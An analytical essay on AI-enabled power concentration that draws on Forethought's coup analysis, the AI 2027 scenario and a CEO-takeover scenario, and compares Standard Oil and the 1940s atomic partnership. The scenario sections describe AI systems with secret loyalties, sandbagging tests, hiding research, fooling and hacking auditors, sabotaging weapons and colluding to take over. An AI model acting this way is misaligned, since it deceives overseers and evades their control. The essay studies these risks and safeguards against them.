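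*Accessing the state* describes one way power-sharing can last in a dictatorship. When a dictator gives members of the elite high government posts, they gain money, prestige and supporters of their own. Over time they become able to challenge the dictator, and this threat keeps the dictator sharing power. The equivalent for AI companies would be to give rivals things they could use against the winner, such as a large share of the computing power, their own copies of the best system or the keys needed to retrain it, rather than a seat on a board that the winner could dissolve.

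The drawback is that more companies would then have a dangerous technology. Gan finds that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, the race would slow to the same pace as under a binding common rule, because nobody could get ahead. But he warns that foreign rivals would get the findings, and that developers could keep some research private. Sharing copies of a finished superintelligence would be riskier still, since a single careless or malicious owner might cause a disaster. A leader could reduce that risk by giving its rivals joint control of one system, but the rivals would have to get their keys to it while they could still withhold cooperation if the leader refused.

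## How one developer's lead could become unaccountable power

Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, because someone with capable AI may no longer need soldiers and officials, who could refuse to take part. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize power, and how to prevent it.

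The paper is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills that help someone seize power, such as weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking. It estimates that by 2030 a leading company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies. Davidson explains why in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they mostly side with whoever they expect to win. So plotters capture the radio station, announce that they have already won and hope nobody contradicts them. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest wait to see what happens. In the United States this bluff would probably fail, because soldiers strongly expect one another to stick to the Constitution.

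Nobody yet knows what automated soldiers would do, because that depends on their training. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with the secret loyalty of 10% of the AI systems if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A cautious developer might train AI systems to do nothing when in doubt.

### The three risk factors

An AI workforce could become loyal to one person without anybody planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, a company builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but management argues that this would hurt productivity. Later, the boss tells the system to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. No law forbids that, so it obeys. In another, an army in a hurry trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling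 which takes priority if they conflict. These examples are believable because every step before the last is an ordinary decision by busy people.

The second risk factor is secret loyalties in AI systems. Installing one today would take a lot of skilled work, and colleagues would probably notice. If AI did the research, a chief executive could have a loyalty installed without involving another human. That generation of AI could then pass the loyalty on to the next, and a later generation could end up controlling weapons for the army. Tools for detecting loyalties will also improve, so it is unclear whether they would catch this. Davidson and his co-authors worry that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or will see too little of its models and training data.

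The third is exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities, which could come about between AI projects or inside one.

Forethought expects fewer developers at the frontier because of runaway AI research, rising training costs and governments that might merge projects for security. A leader could also lobby for rules that hurt its competitors. The field had not visibly narrowed by late 2026. Forethought's April 2025 report counted three developers that had ever topped a difficult science benchmark, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the same three were still close together a year and a half later.

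Access to the newest models could narrow inside a company even while competition between developers stayed strong. Many employees can use these models today because they need them for their work. Once AI did that work, the company could limit dangerous capabilities to a few people on security grounds, and the chief executive could demand an exemption. The chief executive could also hide how good the models were, for example by telling a loyal model to do badly on tests.

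Rivals can prevent the first kind of concentration by keeping up. But they could keep up and still not know who inside OpenAI may use which unreleased model. Someone with a seat on OpenAI's board could at least ask. This is probably the best argument for giving rivals a vote instead of leaving them to compete, but it fails if they have to give up their own AI to get the vote.

### Safeguards, and which of them need a rival

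Forethought recommends rules against using AI for coups, technical measures to enforce the rules, and more people with the power to intervene. Some of these would work even if one developer were far ahead. Others need somebody else with AI that is about as good:

| Safeguard | Does it need rivals with comparable AI? |
|---|---|
| Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups | No, though somebody has to check that the training worked |
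| Log how staff use the models, and make sensitive steps require several people | No |
| Store a digital fingerprint of each model in several safe places | No |
| Give legislators, auditors and many employees access to strategic advice from the best AI | No, as long as the leader really shares it |
| Audit models for secret loyalties | Mostly yes, because a weaker AI may miss them |
| Have AI from different developers monitor each other | Yes |
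| Buy military AI from several suppliers | Yes |

If there were only one project, outsiders would struggle to audit its AI systems for secret loyalties because they would not understand the latest ways to hide or find them. The project could audit itself, but the AI systems doing the audit might have the same loyalty. Buying weapons from several suppliers would not protect against secret loyalties either if all the suppliers used the same developer's AI to design the weapons.

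Forethought wants developers to share information about their most powerful models with their own employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties, AI safety institutes and independent auditors. It does not include competitors, though they matter in its analysis because they are independent and have their own systems. If a government merged the developers into one national project, Forethought suggests letting several organisations sell access to the models the project trains. That would give the losing companies a business and provide jobs for some of their staff, but it would not give either a role in governance.

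A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors reply that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so removing the opportunity would stop most of them. Some safeguards are also hard for one person to remove. A president cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service alone, and other powerful people would resist losing their say over a project, though their resistance works only while they still have some power of their own.

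### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

Analysts have also written detailed scenarios of how a winner might treat its rivals. Writing one forces the writer to decide who gets which position and why, but the scenarios are invented, so they aren't evidence that anything will happen.

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who call it a forecast, not a recommendation. In one of its two endings, the leading American company, OpenBrain, discovers that its newest model has been hiding research so that it can make the next model loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts the model down and rebuilds with a weaker one that is easier to monitor. This slowdown eliminates OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent, the Chinese project, so the President looks to OpenBrain's American competitors for more computing power.

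The rival companies' leaders want to stay powerful, and they trust OpenBrain's safety record much less than OpenBrain does. They agree not to resist if they can join the project. The President then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to it, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The Act is a real law that lets the government make companies accept national defence contracts, and according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), it may be enough to put all AGI development into one project.

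The rivals' chief executives get votes, and much of their staff gets jobs. Their shareholders do badly because the chief executives accept token payments for the computing power and don't sue. In effect, the executives trade their shareholders' property for their own seats. Real shareholders would probably object, and a court might agree with them.

The new Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and the merged companies, and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave. Orders the committee approves outrank orders from any single project leader. Every member can also read the logs of what everyone else asks the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot against the others. Even so, some members end up with more influence than others, as executives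 who have thought less about superintelligence accept titles that stop mattering within months.

During the 2028 presidential election, the committee's AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world, but the members support different candidates. They decide to give both major parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because each member fears that somebody would tell the public if they didn't. In this case, the committee's divisions do protect outsiders. But when the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI, the Vice President answers that Congress is too slow, and most voters accept this. The members also wonder whether anything should stop the committee itself from becoming too hungry for power, but they mostly avoid the question.

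By the end, nearly everyone has enough money, but even the richest tycoon ranks below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". Rodriguez and Cox call this an irreversible concentration of power. In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said the ending was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for, though he was warning about developers pausing to solve alignment at the last minute.

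In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a follow-up from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, Alex Kastner writes that the team considers "the extreme consolidation of power" into the committee a "less-than-desirable component" of the ending. The concern makes sense given the plot, in which ten to twenty people make decisions for everybody and write their own rules, and voters can remove only a few of them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that AI 2040, a later plan from Kokotajlo's team, would instead have several companies reach comparable capability.

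### A chief executive's quiet takeover

Kastner's own scenario has a similar committee, but the committee controls nothing. He assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want, that outsiders can't reliably tell what those goals are, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive is power-hungry. He admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, because a developer that can't check an AI's goals would have trouble giving it the right ones.

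In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive expects the government to take notice soon and push him aside. AI already does most of the company's research, and other AI systems monitor the work. He has private access to a version of the AI that refuses nothing and keeps no logs. He asks it whether it could make all the company's models secretly loyal to him. It could, if someone switched off some of the monitors and gave it access to certain databases and computers.

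In August he goes ahead. He has been quietly collecting administrator permissions. The company has recently found Chinese spies, so he claims to be running a secret investigation into insiders, and a few obedient employees give him the rest of the access he needs. Copies of the AI then train the next model, Agent-4, on doctored data.

Later that year, the President creates an Oversight Committee and the chief executive loses his special access, but by then neither change makes a difference. When other members think about grabbing power for themselves, Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. It also builds its successor, Agent-5, with the same loyalty.

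In early 2028 OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals. The committee, under Agent-5's influence, lobbies for a single national project. The President shuts the rivals down, though officially the arrangement is something like an equal partnership. The rivals' chief executives, who are on bad terms with OpenBrain's, demand that their own AIs audit Agent-5 for hidden loyalties. The government allows the audit, but Agent-5 recognises the tests, rearranges its internals to mislead the auditors and hacks their equipment, so the tests find nothing. The rivals, who are envious of OpenBrain, still don't believe the result, and everyone else puts their doubts down to envy.

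After that, the takeover is mostly political. Agent-5 writes the chief executive's speeches, promotes flattering stories about him on social media and undermines his opponents at important moments. It also designs weapons for the Pentagon with hidden flaws that he could exploit. An ally of the chief executive wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. He gradually replaces the new president's other advisers with his own people, until he holds the real power and the president is a figurehead.

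Members of Kastner's team put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI doesn't itself take over. The chance is higher if it includes small groups taking power. These are guesses by people who study AI risk for a living.

Readers of the scenario objected to the politics more than to the secret loyalty. One doubted that slightly slanted media and a little sabotage could raise anyone's odds of becoming dictator more than about tenfold, for example from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. He added that TikTok could never have put a candidate friendly to the Chinese government into power. He partly changed his mind after another reader pointed out that Agent-5 is supposed to be wildly better than humans at politics. Kastner thought that a system that knew what everybody wanted and could act everywhere at once might need only the skill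 of the best human politicians. Another reader replied that there is evidence of AI nudging large groups of people, but none of AI getting a particular person to do a particular thing.

Another objection was that the plan might backfire on the chief executive. To keep its loyalty secret, an AI has to evade monitoring and secretly pass values on to its successor, and an AI that is good at this could do the same for its own goals. Kastner himself makes the related point that, from the outside, an AI loyal to a chief executive looks just like one that is using him and will turn on him later. The chief executive would have to be unreasonably confident to go ahead, and Kastner hopes this might deter some people.

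### Taking over by getting rich

A company that became rich enough might not need to deceive anybody about its AI's loyalties. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional company called Apex AI, whose system learns in 2029 to do AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors are only months behind. The American government, afraid of China, puts all the country's AI development under an Oversight Council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

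By 2032, AI companies provide most of the federal government's tax revenue. The president wants to stop Apex from merging with a competitor, Paradox AI, because together they would control 60% of the computing power for American AI. The council's economic models predict economic collapse and a Chinese victory if he does, so he drops the idea. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger hear that it is good for the country, usually from a model that Apex or Paradox built. By 2035, executives of the two companies could seize the council outright, but they don't need to, because their AI systems already draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options.

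Governments now have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and productive, because citizens pay the taxes. That reason would disappear if a few AI companies paid the taxes instead. A company could also outgrow the rest of the economy. If it started with 1% of the world's output, which is more than any company earns today, and doubled every year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would have half of the world's output after about seven years and 99% after about fourteen.

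Real companies run out of customers, land and electricity long before that, and 80,000 Hours accepts that many complications make this outcome less likely. Fourteen years is also plenty of time for a government to raise taxes or break the company up. The Apex scenario only works if the government is unwilling to do either, and most of the plot describes how Apex makes it unwilling.

### Would rivals at the table make the winner accountable?

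To hold the winning developer accountable, somebody has to understand what it is doing, find out when it does something wrong, want to object, and have enough power for the objection to have an effect. Rival executives would be good at some of these things.

Rival developers' staff would understand the technology better than almost anybody else. A trustee or a member of Congress has probably never trained a frontier model, whereas a rival's head of research would know which logs to ask for and which excuses were nonsense. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside safety researchers after it slows down, and they help expose the deceptive model by questioning isolated copies of it until the copies contradict one another. The scenario is fictional, but the technique is sensible, and people from other companies are less likely to share the winner's blind spots. Their advantage wouldn't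 last, though. By the time OpenBrain has a superintelligence, the AI is trying to teach the company's own engineers what it has been doing, and they fall further and further behind.

Finding a secret loyalty is harder, and the usual deal works against the rivals. In both *AI 2027* and Kastner's scenario, they give up their computing power and join the winner's project. They get a seat on the committee but can no longer build an AI good enough to check what they are told there. Kastner's auditors also start about six months after the chief executive has corrupted the models. Kastner chose to make the audit fail, so his scenario doesn't prove that a real one would. It does suggest that a rival should start its audit while the two systems are still close, and should keep enough chips to go on developing its own. Such an audit would be far more promising with a lead of about seven weeks, as in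 late 2026, than with one of three to six months.

A rival could also keep the fingerprints that Forethought recommends. A fingerprint is a short code that anyone can calculate from a model's parameters, and it changes if somebody alters the model. Checking one doesn't require an advanced AI. A matching fingerprint shows only that nobody has altered the model since the code was made, so it can't reveal whether the model was already disloyal.

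Publicly available models would be a poor substitute for a rival developer's own models. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that public models cannot effectively check a superintelligence once AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. Companies may also delay releasing models that are good enough at hacking to be dangerous.

Rivals would certainly want to object, because they have lost a race to somebody they may dislike, and catching the winner in a plot could get their companies back. Everyone else knows they have these motives, so nobody in Kastner's scenario listens to them. A competitor's accusation is credible only if a neutral person can check the evidence.

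Rivals may also lose their motive to expose the leading developer once they share control with it. An executive who shares control of a superintelligence has more to lose from a public scandal than one who runs a struggling competitor. Paradox, for example, starts as a competitor that could have exposed Apex, then becomes its partner. The council's other members could outvote Apex six to three, but they rely on Apex's software for information about what is happening.

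The main objection to a committee of former competitors is that it could become a cartel that answers to nobody outside it. Standard Oil's trustees, for example, included former competitors, whose role was not to protect customers. In *AI 2027*, the shared logs and joint approvals protect the committee's members from each other. Outsiders benefit mainly because a member might leak, and the threat of a leak restrains the committee only while Congress, the courts and the public can still act on it.

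Including rival executives in governance would probably make a one-man dictatorship less likely, because a plotter would have to fool or recruit more people, any of whom might talk. That benefit is worth having, but power would rest with ten or twenty unaccountable people instead of one, and the arrangement would do nothing by itself for everyone else.

The public might not welcome such a group either. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public's interest, and 49% had the same confidence in the military. Respondents had somewhat less confidence in most technology companies, less still in the federal government, and the least in Facebook. A committee of technology executives and federal officials would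 leave out the researchers, whom respondents trusted most. The result is only a rough guide, though, because Zhang and Dafoe did the survey years before ChatGPT and asked about AI in general, not about who should control a superintelligence.

### If the AI itself is the greater danger

All of this assumes that the AI does what somebody wants. If it doesn't, it matters much less who is on the committee. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese superintelligences are both misaligned and secretly make a deal with each other. Leaders and managers stay in their roles only for show, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

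80,000 Hours ranks a takeover by AI as the most pressing problem, above people using AI to concentrate power. It also concedes that concentration could help, because a sole developer has no competitors and so has less reason to skimp on safety, and because terrorists are less likely to get hold of dangerous capabilities that only one organisation has. Adding rivals could undo some of these benefits. If more people have access to the most powerful system, there are more passwords to steal and more people who can order it to do something reckless. If each rival keeps its own superintelligence, several systems could go wrong instead of one.

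However, getting to a single developer may be dangerous even if having one is safe. 80,000 Hours says that companies and governments would take bigger risks if they expected the winner to get everything, and the race models show the same effect. Rivals might also make the winner more careful. OpenBrain's original committee votes to slow down by only six to four, so two changed votes would have defeated the motion. The merged companies' leaders are more worried about OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain is, and people like them would have made the majority more secure. Including them doesn't guarantee caution, though, because after they join, the President consults the committee and still chooses to race China.

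Safeguards against the two dangers conflict most over sharing copies of a powerful system, and least over inspecting it. An audit for hidden goals can find either a loyalty to the chief executive or a goal that nobody intended. Forethought wants several trusted groups to have monitored access to dangerous capabilities, rather than one group having sole access or everyone having access through a general release. Letting a rival inspect the winner's system, but not run it freely, would add little to the danger of a takeover by AI.

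### Whether a company could do it at all

80,000 Hours gives several reasons why power might stay spread out. AI may not be much better than people at persuasion or research. Automated research may speed up progress only a little, so that no developer gets far ahead. Existing regulators, voters and journalists may cope better than pessimists expect, since nearly all of them would lose if power became concentrated. And people who fear that their AI is misaligned will be more reluctant to risk their lives by trusting it to obey them.

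These reasons apply more strongly to a company than to a government, because a company begins without an army and the state can cut off its electricity. In Forethought's scenario of a corporate coup, the company has to automate its own staff and then much of industry, raise trillions of dollars and build a huge robot workforce before anybody tries to stop it. The chief executive then tells the robots to make thousands of tiny armed drones. Davidson and his co-authors think AI could shorten this process to months, but somebody would presumably notice the factories being built.

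A head of state already has the army and the legal authority. Davidson told AXRP that leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power, as in Venezuela and more recently Hungary, are a more realistic threat to a democracy than a military coup. Replacing soldiers with robots might make those checks easier to dismantle, because under current American law it could be legal to program the robots simply to obey the President. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government supervision of AI companies could prevent a coup by a company executive but make one by a government official easier.

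This changes whom rivals would need to check. In *AI 2027*, the President sits on the same committee as the executives whose companies he has just shut down. They may be able to outvote him, but they no longer have companies they could use to resist him.

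## What industrial and nuclear winners did with their rivals

In *AI 2027*, the rival chief executives hand over their companies' chips for seats on a committee. Real competitors have made similar trades. In the 1870s, most of America's large oil refiners sold out to John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, and several ended up running it. In 1943, Britain merged much of its atomic bomb project into the American one and got a veto over the bomb's use. The refiners kept their shares and influence for decades, but Britain lost its veto in less than five years.

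The difference arose mainly because Standard Oil still needed the refiners' skills, and courts protected the refiners' shares. The United States soon needed little from Britain except uranium, and no court could enforce their agreement.

### The Cleveland purchases of 1872

In 1870 Standard Oil had about 10% of American refining, and its home town, Cleveland, had about 26 refineries. Rockefeller first arranged to absorb his strongest local competitor, Clark, Payne & Co. *The Merger Movement of the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in Cleveland* (Kotani, 1999) says a less farsighted man would have started with the weak firms. On 1 January 1872 Standard raised its capital from $1 million to $2.5 million, which gave it shares to offer the other owners, and Rockefeller went to see them one at a time.

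He also had a threat, the South Improvement Company. PBS's *The Cleveland Massacre* describes it as a secret alliance between the railroads and a few large refiners. Its members would get rebates on their own freight and a payment for oil that their competitors shipped, so a refiner outside the alliance would have helped pay the members' freight bills.

The best-known account of what followed is in journalist Ida Tarbell's 1904 history, in a chapter reproduced by PageTutor. Her father was an independent oil man, so she had reason to dislike Rockefeller, but she quoted sworn testimony at length. Rockefeller told the owners that outsiders had no chance. His appraisers would value each refinery, and the owner could take cash or Standard shares. "I advise you to take the stock," he said. Within three months, at least 21 of the 26 had sold, and Standard's capacity had grown from about 1,500 barrels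 a day to 10,000, over a fifth of the national total. Six of the sales took place within 48 hours, according to a Columbia Law School student paper that draws on Ron Chernow's biography of Rockefeller.

Standard offered low prices. One firm valued its works at $150,000 but sold them for about $65,000 because, a partner testified, there was only one buyer. Robert Hanna's firm had paid $75,000 for a refinery that earned about 30% a year on that investment. Standard's appraiser valued it at $45,000, or two years' profits.

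The alliance collapsed almost at once. Its directors had rejected a man they distrusted, and he took revenge by telling people in the oil-producing districts about the scheme. Then a railroad office put the secret freight rates into force by mistake, and the public outcry destroyed the South Improvement Company, though Standard kept the refineries. Those who design a committee of rivals might consider whom they exclude, since anyone who knows about a plan and gets nothing from it has a motive to expose it.

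Historians and economists disagree about how much coercion there was. McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, reviewed the record of the later federal lawsuit, counted at least 17 Cleveland purchases and found no real evidence of coercion. He pointed out that Standard usually employed the people it bought out and often made them shareholders, and that people it had victimised would have made poor employees. But McGee was mainly looking for price wars and set the railroad rebates aside as a separate subject, while the sellers who testified in the 1870s had complained about freight rather than prices.

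The rival refiners may have exaggerated what their plants were worth, but several of them told much the same story, and Rockefeller's own brother confirmed the threats under questioning. Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, also conclude that the railroads helped Standard acquire refineries and kept new ones from starting up. They explain that the railroads had formed a cartel and used Standard to police it. Standard moved its shipments from one line to another until each had its agreed share. Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, calls this the dominant theory but thinks that nobody understands Standard's success well yet.

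### Why buying rivals was cheaper than fighting them

The Supreme Court later condemned Standard for predatory pricing, among other things (Leslie 2012, *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*). Predatory pricing means selling below cost until competitors give up, then raising the price. McGee argued that the strategy would have been foolish. If a company with 75% of the market and the same costs as its competitors sells below cost, it loses three times as much as all of them together. The competitors can also shut down and wait. Even if they go bankrupt, somebody can buy their plants cheaply and start again when the price goes up.

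Buying the competitors avoids all this. The buyer starts earning monopoly profits at once and can share some of them with the sellers, so both do better than in a price war. McGee thought the most important things to buy might be people, because replacing skilled managers and engineers could take longer than building a refinery. He wrote that, short of murder, the only way to stop them from coming back as competitors was to "hire, retire, or share with them".

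The figures support him on this. Standard acquired 123 refineries, many of them in order to close them, and dismantled at least 75. Only a minority were useful. Most of the former owners stayed. Rockefeller and his colleague John Archbold testified that most of the businesses continued under their old managers, and the government's own lawyers found only a few cases between 1872 and 1880 in which the old owners got no shares in Standard and kept no interest in their own firms.

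The argument is much weaker for an AI developer with superintelligence, because it depends on the winner having about the same costs as its rivals. A winner whose AI did the work far more cheaply could undersell its rivals and still make a profit, so it would have no price war to avoid. It also wouldn't need their managers.

### Rivals who ended up in charge

A document on PageTutor shows that Oliver Payne, whose firm Rockefeller had absorbed first, was signing contracts as Standard's vice-president by 1883. In 1874 and 1875 Standard secretly bought the leading refiners of Pittsburgh, Philadelphia and New York, whose owners, Charles Lockhart, W. G. Warden and Charles Pratt, stayed on as associates. The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, another chapter of Tarbell's history, quotes Rockefeller's partner Henry Flagler telling Congress that they might have called it a copartnership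 if Standard had not been a corporation.

Henry Rogers came to Standard with Pratt's firm. When a New York committee asked him in 1879 how the two companies were connected, he would say only that they worked in harmony. Archbold had campaigned against the South Improvement Company as a young refiner in the Pennsylvania oil country. He joined Standard in 1875, and by the end of the century he was running it day to day.

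Rivals who could re-enter the business got the best terms. David Reighard sold Standard a refinery in 1886, started another in Pittsburgh the next year, and sold that one after less than two years, along with a large plant he was still building in Philadelphia. The Pittsburgh and Philadelphia plants had cost him $200,000 to $250,000 each. Standard paid $50,000 in cash and about $1.2 million in certificates of the trust that by then controlled it, which was at least two and a half times what he had spent. McGee quotes Reighard saying that he had to go after the certificates several times before he got them. The Cleveland owners of 1872, who believed that they could not go on competing, had settled for about half of what they had spent.

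There were many people like Reighard. Independent refiners' share of capacity rose from 9% in 1881 to 23% in 1884 (Kotani 1998, *The Growth and Reorganization of Refining Capacity*). C. J. Castle, for example, went into business with a partner on no more than $10,000, sold out to Standard three years later, worked for it for about 14 years and then left to start a rival marketing firm. Today a developer that had sold its chips and lost its researchers would need many billions of dollars to start again, and perhaps the winner's permission to buy chips.

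### Nine trustees and everyone else

In January 1882 Standard Oil's owners transferred their shares to nine trustees in exchange for trust certificates. Tarbell printed the agreement in an appendix, which Project Gutenberg reproduces. The trustees served three-year terms, with three leaving each year, and the certificate holders elected their successors with one vote per share. At least four of the first nine trustees, Payne, Warden, Pratt and Archbold, had run competing firms.

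Rockefeller could not outvote them on his own. When the trust broke up ten years later, he held 256,854 of its 972,500 shares, about 26%, according to PageTutor's *Forms of Mr. Rockefeller's Certificate of Holdings in the Standard Oil Trust*. He needed the agreement of former competitors, so including them prevented one-man rule, at least formally.

The trust did much less for the small refiners who had taken shares. A New York Senate committee found in 1888 that the nine trustees together owned a majority of the certificates, so they could re-elect themselves without anyone else's votes. Small holders had no real say, but their shares were valuable. The trust's property more than doubled in value in six years, and it paid more than $50 million in dividends.

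The former rivals on Standard's board did not protect refiners who stayed outside the company. In March 1885 men from Standard's pipeline business persuaded a small Ohio railroad to charge them 10 cents a barrel, charge everyone else 35 cents, and give them 25 cents of each 35 it collected. George Rice, an independent refiner, shipped 1,360 barrels on these terms, so $340 of his freight money went to his competitors. They returned it six months later. By then Rice had begun to build his own pipeline, and the railroad eventually lost both his business and Standard's.

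Customers fared no better. In 1899 a federal commission asked Archbold whether Standard's power let it charge more than it could under competition, and he answered, "Well, I hope so." Rogers, asked why moving oil by pipeline had not become cheaper in 20 years, said they were not in business for their health. Both men had once competed with Rockefeller, but after they began sharing in Standard's profits, they had no reason to want lower prices.

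Competitors who stayed outside Standard Oil did more for the public. In 1901 Indianapolis was the only town in Indiana to report competition in oil. Dealers there paid 5½ cents a gallon, while those in 40 of the 53 towns that replied paid between 8 and 10½. Tarbell thought Standard cut its prices in such places to drive competitors out. McGee thought the extra supply would have lowered prices anyway. On either explanation, the independent company's presence brought the price down.

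### What the courts changed

In 1889 the attorney general of Ohio, David Watson, read a book about trusts that included the Standard Oil trust agreement, which had been secret until the year before. He saw that Standard Oil of Ohio had broken state law by letting outside trustees run it, and in May 1890 he sued. Powerful people pressed him to drop the case, and a later attorney general alleged that there had been six attempts to bribe Watson. In March 1892 the state's supreme court ordered the company to leave the trust.

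The trustees then dissolved the trust and supervised its winding-up themselves. The government later alleged that they had done it in a way that kept them in control, according to the Supreme Court argument on Applied Antitrust. In 1899 they moved everything into a New Jersey company. The U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against that arrangement in 1909, and the Supreme Court upheld the main ruling in May 1911. The circuit court's *Supplemental Decree* lists seven men who had carried out the illegal combination. Three of them, Payne, Archbold and Rogers, had been rivals or partners in rival firms, and a fourth was Pratt's son.

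The judges broke up Standard Oil but let it distribute the shares in its subsidiaries to its shareholders in proportion to their holdings. A refiner who had taken stock in 1872 and kept it therefore ended up with stakes in dozens of oil companies. The public had to wait longer to benefit from the break-up. Time's *The Standard Oil* reported that the companies still practically acted as one.

The written promise to the refiners who took shares lasted through two dissolutions and almost 40 years, because they owned something that a court would recognise and Standard never became stronger than the courts. But breaking up Standard took 21 years, from Watson's lawsuit to the Supreme Court's decision. The delay was tolerable because Standard could overcharge people in the meantime but couldn't disable the government. A winner with superintelligence might be able to disable the government long before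 a court reached a verdict.

### Britain's share in the bomb

Britain was ahead in atomic research in 1941. Its scientists had concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. When President Roosevelt suggested that the two countries work together, the British showed little enthusiasm. By the summer of 1942 the Americans had overtaken them. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was a dwindling asset and that Britain should merge its project with the American one while it still had something to contribute. In January 1943 the Americans stopped sharing most of their results, and Churchill spent months getting them to start again.

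The result was a short secret agreement, whose text is in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Roosevelt and Churchill agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and never to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. They set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian, which would settle any dispute about what the agreement meant. Britain thus got something of all three roles:

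| Role | What Britain got | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | A veto over the bomb's use, and two of six committee seats | Britain consented to its use on Japan in July 1945, and gave up the veto in January 1948 |
| Stake | Whatever commercial benefits the President considered fair | The 1948 arrangement lifted this restriction on British industry |
| Job | Places for British scientists in the American project | Most went home soon after the war |

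Churchill also accepted a limit on sharing information. Scientists working on the same problem could exchange everything, but information about building large plants, which Britain would later need to make its own bomb, would depend on case-by-case arrangements.

### How the promises ended

The two leaders extended the deal at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park in September 1944. They promised that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", according to a State Department summary. In November 1945 the new leaders of the United States and Britain, along with Canada's prime minister, promised one another "full and effective cooperation".

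They soon disagreed about what this meant. In an April 1946 letter, published by the State Department, the Canadian embassy wrote that Canada had always given the Americans full information on its own work. President Truman told the British that he had not promised to help them build a plant. That August, a year after the bomb was first used, he signed the Atomic Energy Act. It ended the promised collaboration by barring the sharing of atomic secrets with any other country, and it set the death penalty for the worst breaches.

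Almost nobody in Congress knew that the Quebec Agreement existed. The Americans could not find their copy of the Hyde Park paper because somebody who did not recognize the project's code name, "Tube Alloys", had filed it with the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide.

The commitment problem was more complicated here because the president who had made the promises was dead, and the legislators who broke them had never agreed to them. A rival that relied on an AI company's word would run a similar risk. The winning company might want to share its technology with a developer in London or Beijing, but the US government could make that a crime.

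Britain still formally had its veto. Two leading senators learned of it in 1947, were appalled, and wanted it removed before Britain received more American aid. The two countries had also been dividing the Belgian Congo's uranium ore equally, so Britain was stockpiling ore it could not yet use while the American programme ran short. In January 1948, Britain gave up the veto and let the Americans take all the Congo's ore for two years, in return for information on a short list of subjects.

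The Americans kept this deal as informal as they could. In its speaking notes, the State Department described the deal as the minutes of a committee meeting, which would not need the Senate's approval, and hoped that nobody would have to hand out copies. In October 1949 a British minister told Parliament that cooperation rested on arrangements made "from time to time" by the committee (Hansard, 1949). More than six years after the deal, Churchill was still explaining why the government had not published it (Hansard, 1954).

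### Why cooperation came back in 1958

Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union alarmed the US government by launching the first satellite. In July 1958 Congress changed the law to let the President share weapons information with allies that had made substantial progress on their own. Only Britain qualified, and it signed an agreement with the United States that is still in force.

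The United States refused to help Britain with the bomb when Britain needed help most, and offered help after Britain had shown it could build one alone. By then, refusing could no longer keep Britain from having the bomb, and sharing saved both countries from paying for the same work twice. Britain regained access to American information and later got submarine missiles, but it did not get a veto over American weapons. The closest it came was a 1952 understanding that the two governments would decide jointly on the use of American bomber bases in Britain, which it got because the bases were on its soil.

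Britain's example suggests that a rival AI developer should keep its own research going, but the rival could not count on the same opportunity to catch up if the leading system was improving itself and its owner was willing to disable competitors. Britain had 12 years between the 1946 Act and the 1958 agreement. The American bomb didn't improve itself in that time, and the United States didn't use its monopoly to stop British or Soviet work.

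### The offer to the Soviet Union

The most ambitious attempt to share control of the bomb came from advisers to the winner, the United States. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, published a plan by a group of consultants. David Lilienthal chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, strongly influenced its work.

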